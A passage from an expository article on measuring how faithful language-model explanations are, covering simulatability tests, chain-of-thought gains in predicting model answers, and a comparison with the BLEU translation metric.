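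The language models that replace people can introduce errors of their own. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) presents evidence that these models can make good predictions without using the explanation. For example, a language model may predict that a news classifier will choose "sport" because the article is obviously about football. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the category names, but an explanation may then score well merely by revealing them. In either case, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation describes the classifier's reasoning.

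Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reduce the first problem by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. A model answers one question about a Wikipedia passage and explains its answer. GPT-5-mini then predicts the model's answer to a second question about the same passage, once with the explanation and once without it. The table gives the average gain in exactly correct predictions from seeing the explanation, for three small models.

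| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and word | 8.6 |
| Selected evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2.1 |
| Model's own explanation, written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Model's chain of thought | 21.5 |

The first three rows use the same attribution method, which deletes or replaces parts of the passage and measures the effect. Naming one important word didn't help, and adding that word to the important sentence reduced the gain. A word can strongly affect one answer and still barely help a reader predict the next. The rewritten version shows that fluent explanations aren't necessarily useful either. An attribution's score on a deletion test is therefore not enough for choosing explanations by their predictive value.

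Better predictions are not good evidence of faithfulness either. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and had it predict a different model's answers. Llama's chains improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the gain carried over to models that hadn't written the chains. The chains apparently helped mainly by drawing attention to relevant facts in the passage. The remaining 5.8 points are better evidence that the chains contained something specific to Llama.

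*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also measures improvement over predictions made without an explanation. It uses naturally occurring pairs of inputs from seven domains, and reports that models' self-explanations have an advantage that comes from self-knowledge. Unlike Hong and Roth, it treats predictive gain as a measure of faithfulness, so some connection between predictive gain and faithfulness is true by definition. This may be reasonable if "faithful" means "lets a reader anticipate the model", but predictive gain doesn't establish which words or steps the model used. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design with both people and language models. Adding faithfulness scores to such an experiment would allow the direct comparison that developers need.

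### An imperfect score that worked

Machine translation is the standard example of an imperfect metric guiding research. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts how many short sequences of words in a machine's translation also occur in human translations of the same text, so it penalises a good translation that uses different words. Even so, developers used it for years to compare systems, and translation improved greatly. Hsia and colleagues make a similar argument, but they cite ROUGE, a related metric better known for scoring summaries. They argue that optimising a benchmark is legitimate if people can raise the score only by making real technical progress.

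Like BLEU, explanation metrics are cheap and fast to run, and they can detect large differences between methods. But people who know both languages can read two translations and say which is better, so researchers could check BLEU against human judgements and notice when the two diverged. Explanation metrics often lack such a check, because nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing explanations on models with planted rules, and they can use practical tasks to check whether explanations are useful, but neither approach directly shows whether an explanation is faithful to an ordinary model.

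The other missing condition is that the metric scores what the user will see. BLEU scores the translation the user will read, so a developer can't raise the score without changing the translation. Deletion metrics score a model's response to fragments of input that the user will never submit, which is why Hsia and colleagues could raise the scores while leaving the rationales unchanged.
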